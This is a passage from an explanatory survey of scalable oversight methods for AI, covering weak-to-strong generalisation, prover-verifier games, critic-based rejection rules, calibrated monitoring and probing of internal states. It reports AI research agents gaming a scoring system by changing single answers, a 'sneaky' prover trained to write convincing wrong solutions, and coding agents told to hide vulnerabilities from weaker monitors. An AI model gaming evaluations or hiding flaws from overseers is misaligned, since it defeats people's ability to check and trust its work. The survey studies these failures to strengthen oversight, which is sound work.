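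Later work has improved the scores but done less to settle this doubt. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a strong model knows the answer to a question. The classifier was trained only on science questions, but it also worked to some degree on other subjects and on mathematics problems. A developer could use a reliable version to decide when to trust the strong model over its supervisor.

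*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies strong models that become confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. It suggests that high variance in the strong model can give early warning of these failures. A critic that had learned $H$ thoroughly might give no such warning, because its wrong answers might not vary.

The largest reported gain came from AI agents doing the research. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, including one that trained the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one. The best method recovered 23% of the gap on a chat-preference test. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

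That figure is probably optimistic, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some discovered they could change a single answer and see from the score whether it was right. The best method transferred to new mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the strongest methods on a production model, it improved by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the model's judgements.

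The agents also needed a score based on correct answers to know which ideas worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) see this as the basic problem with relying on generalisation. Their example is a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure something slightly different from honesty, the model may learn that instead, and nobody can directly measure how well it designs the experiments.

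They see two ways forward. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, or find a better way to evaluate the real task. The second would largely remove the need for trust.

A developer could still run a partial test by training the critic only on flaws that evaluators confirm in ten minutes, then testing it on flaws that take a specialist a month to confirm. A hundred test cases would take about eight years of specialist time, which a large developer could fund. A critic that had learned what ordinary evaluators accept would fail, so a pass would be good evidence against that shortcut. However, a critic that had learned what specialists accept could still pass.

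### Training the policy to write checkable work

A developer can try to stop the policy from producing flaws that people can't confirm, instead of trusting critiques that report them. The policy can solve the problem in any way, but it must give its answer in a form where people could see any error. For example, a policy that designs bridges might have to use standard parts and methods that an ordinary engineer can follow.

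*Prover–verifier games*, which Cem Anil and others proposed in 2021, turn this into a training method. Their early version dealt with yes-or-no questions, and trained a prover to give convincing proofs when the answer was yes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to grade-school mathematics, where the prover also had to find the answer. Training proceeds in rounds:

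1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A larger prover practises in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the process repeats.

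The goal has two parts. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. If $\pi$ is the prover, $v$ the verifier's score from 0 to 1, and $\pi'$ any rival prover, soundness requires that

$$\pi'(x) \text{ is wrong} \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

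for every problem $x$. Perfect soundness would leave no errors above the verifier's ceiling. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game achieves both properties, but real training only makes the verifier robust to the kinds of attack that it has met or that resemble them.

They then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The researchers were surprised that work written for a small model also became easier for people to check. By contrast, training a prover only for correct answers produced solutions that people found hard to evaluate.

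Making the prover checkable lowered its accuracy, a loss the researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable prover was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Whether a more checkable model is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how many wrong answers people accept. Suppose both models attempt 100 problems. The more accurate model gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and people accept half of its wrong answers. The checkable model gets 60 right and 40 wrong, but people accept only one in ten of its wrong answers. If people also accept every correct answer, they accept 90 answers from the accurate model, 10 of them wrong, and 64 from the checkable model, 4 of them wrong. A developer who chooses the checkable model gives up 20 correct answers to avoid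 6 accepted errors, which makes sense for medical advice but probably not for trivia.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the job between two models. The solver learns only to find correct answers. The translator learns to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same final answer.

| Model | Correct answers on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
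| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both goals | 22.3% |

The translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with a single prover probably exaggerates the benefit, because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say this may have caused much of its loss of accuracy. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, only observing that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

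Both experiments trained the verifier on problems with known answers, so neither shows how to train for checkability when nobody knows the answers. The mathematics was also easy enough for people to check, given more time. The results are therefore evidence that training can make checking faster, but not that it can help an evaluator who lacks a concept needed to check the work.

A more basic objection is that some good work may have no checkable form. A translator can't turn a prediction about a drug's effects in thirty years into something an evaluator can verify today. Bowkis and colleagues think that solutions for aligning very advanced AI may rest on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns learned from vast amounts of data. A developer who insists on checkable work would have to do without such solutions. This is a safer failure than accepting a hidden flaw, as long as the developer can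 wait.

The sneaky prover may itself be a useful source of planted flaws that are subtler than those most contractors would think of. Researchers could use these flaws to measure how often evaluators reject correct critiques.

### Rejecting outputs with an unresolved objection

Ordinary critique-based training doesn't penalize the policy for flaws that the evaluator can't confirm. A developer could instead fail any output unless somebody resolves every objection to it. This would create an incentive to avoid unconfirmable flaws, but it would also fail some sound work.

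The reliable critic from earlier objects to 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs if evaluators can resolve none of its objections and the developer rejects every output it objects to.

| Outputs with a flaw | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Flawed share of accepted outputs | Sound outputs lost per flaw stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
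| 20% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 2.7% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 450 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 0.6% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 0.1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 999 of 9,990 | 0.01% | 111 |

The developer loses about a tenth of the sound work in every row, but gets much less for it when flaws are rare. As before, $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are flawed, and $t$ and $f$ are the critic's objection rates for flawed and sound outputs. Let $L$ be the harm from releasing a flawed output and $B$ the benefit from releasing a sound one. Rejection is worthwhile when

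$$\frac{L}{B} > \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t}.$$

If 1% of outputs are flawed, the harm from a flaw has to be more than 11 times the benefit of a sound output. A hidden vulnerability in a bank's software would easily be that harmful, but a clumsy sentence in a summary would not.

The calculation treats the critic's error rates as fixed, but training can change them. If the policy earns reward by avoiding objections, it may learn to avoid flaws or to produce the 10% of flawed outputs that the critic misses. Repeated attempts can also get flaws past the critic. If each rewording of a flawed design has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten rewordings will pass.

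A critic rewarded for every rejection will object to everything, and nobody can prove it wrong. The developer has to reward it on cases with known answers and hope that its error rates stay the same on other cases, so this rule still requires trusting a critic beyond its training.

### Setting the threshold from observed failures

An evaluator who doesn't know the critic's error rates can adjust the rule as failures become known. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) developed a method for AI agents that choose among several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing.

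The agent gives each action $a$ a score $U(a)$ for usefulness. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, give scores of their own. If $q_i(a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for the action and $q_i(a_0)$ is its score for the default, the penalty for the action is

$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

The system chooses the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda\Delta(a)$. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the overseers' penalty $\Delta(a)$ counts. The penalty uses absolute differences, so an overseer also increases it by rating an action much higher than the default. The overseers don't need to agree on what is wrong or produce an objection that anyone can confirm.

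After each decision, the system observes a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the failure rate the developer will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, one failure raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and one safe decision lowers it by 0.015. The system therefore needs 19 safe decisions to return to where it was before a failure.

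The method comes with a guarantee. After $n$ decisions, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\bar\lambda$ is a value high enough to make the system always choose the default. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.3, the allowance above $\alpha$ is 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions, and it shrinks as decisions accumulate. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

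Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, a coding agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the lowest-effort patch was the safe default. In half of the cases, on average, the agent was told to hide a vulnerability in the highest-effort patch. A weaker model then scored each patch in ten calls, and in each call it was given only four random files from the project.

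The last column is an additional calculation. It gives the expected share of issues solved by a developer who ignores the overseers and picks at random between the highest-effort patch and the default. The odds are set so that the developer deploys the same share of vulnerable patches.

| Tolerated failure rate | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
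| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the highest effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept failures close to the target, but this limited how many issues the system solved. At a 5% target, its solve rate was only 2.3 points above the default's, out of a possible gain of 17 points. It beat random choice by only about one to four issues out of 300. The overseers apparently got little information from their four files, and most of the control came from observing which deployed patches were vulnerable.

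Caution reduced performance less in a text-based adventure game, where the losses were avoidable ethical violations. A target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the agent's average reward stayed about the same. The more ethical choices were often good moves as well.

The method requires somebody to observe the loss, which is a serious problem when people can't confirm the flaws. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained vulnerabilities because they had ordered them. If people discover only one failure in five, holding the discovered rate at 5% allows a true rate of 25%. If they discover none, $\lambda$ falls after every decision until it reaches its minimum, where the system is most permissive. In the software version that minimum is zero, so the overseers' concerns no longer count.

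Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when feedback is delayed, but a long delay weakens it. If a developer makes ten decisions a year and harm takes thirty years to appear, the delay covers 300 decisions. After a century, or 1,000 decisions, the delay still adds 30 percentage points to the bound. The guarantee also holds when the observed loss contains random errors, as long as they average out to zero. A specialist's investigation of a random sample could provide such an estimate of the loss from flaws that ordinary evaluators miss, but flaws that specialists also miss would bias the estimate downwards.

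The method controls an average over many decisions, so its inventors don't recommend it for extremely rare catastrophes. For those, a developer could use the safe default whenever an objection is unresolved, and accept the loss of useful work.

### Reading what the model detects from its internal states

Measurements by Saunders and colleagues suggested that a critic model can detect more flaws than it reports, even in its own answers. Developers can see all of a model's internal numbers while it processes an answer, so they could try to use those numbers to tell whether it has detected a flaw, even if its critique doesn't mention one.

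Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in a 2021 report. The aim is to train a *reporter*, a component that uses the model's internal states to answer questions such as "Is this output flawed?" Its answers would not have to persuade anyone, so the reporter could flag flaws that have no convincing critique.

The central difficulty is that a reporter can get every training question right without reporting what the model has detected. It might instead use the internal states to work out what a person would conclude and give that answer, which Burns and colleagues describe as the *human simulator* failure. This is the earlier ambiguity between $F$ and $H$, now in the reporter. Access to internal states helps only if it lets researchers distinguish $F$ from $H$.

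One idea is to use logic in place of labels. Take a claim such as "this patch is safe", and show it to the model once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A *probe*, which is a simple formula applied to the internal states, gives each version a probability of being true, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$. A method from 2022 called Contrast-Consistent Search looks for the probe that minimises

$$\big(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2,$$

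averaged over many claims. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe firmly rejects one version. Truth has both properties, and the method needs no human judgement of which claims are true.

Truth shares its logical consistency with other properties. If evaluators always accept either a claim or its opposite, "an evaluator would accept this" is just as consistent as "this is true". The same goes for "a conservative would agree with this". Logical consistency can rule out noise, but it can't by itself separate truth from a coherent set of human beliefs.

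*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested probes and prompting methods under conditions closer to real oversight. Some methods used no labels, while others were trained on very easy claims, such as which of two numbers is larger. The tests addressed three questions.

**The methods can become less accurate when something else stands out more than the truth.** When the researchers added to mathematics problems a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning better than whether the statements were true, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

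To test the methods on rare flaws, researchers had them tell safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Almost every method had at most a 75% chance of ranking a random safe command above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. The exception was a probe trained only on number comparisons, which reached 87% with a large model but 67% with a smaller one.

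To test whether the methods show when the model has no answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, which have no objectively correct label. The methods were about as confident about the political statements as about the mathematics.

Combining several probes, or mixing easy labels with logical consistency, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and some of their data mixtures were artificial. The results are still a strong warning about the ceiling, because they found these failures by comparing the answers with known labels. When a probe is used in practice on flaws nobody can confirm, it could learn to track human opinion without anyone noticing until it caused serious harm.

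Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a more encouraging result. One of their agents' methods used Contrast-Consistent Search to find a direction in the strong model's internal states, then gave more weight to training examples where the direction's predictions matched the weak supervisor's labels. After further refinement, the method recovered 93% of the gap on chat preferences. The internal states evidently contain useful information that the weak supervisor's labels lack. But the agents developed the method using repeated feedback based on correct answers.

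A probe can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to settle a verdict. If it detects a likely flaw in an output that the critic has passed, a developer can send that output to a specialist for a month of checking. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs have a flaw that only a specialist could confirm, and the specialists have time to check 100. A random sample would contain one flawed output on average. If selecting outputs with the probe made flawed ones ten times as common, the sample would contain ten on average. The specialists' verdicts would also show how well the probe works, at least on flaws that specialists can confirm.
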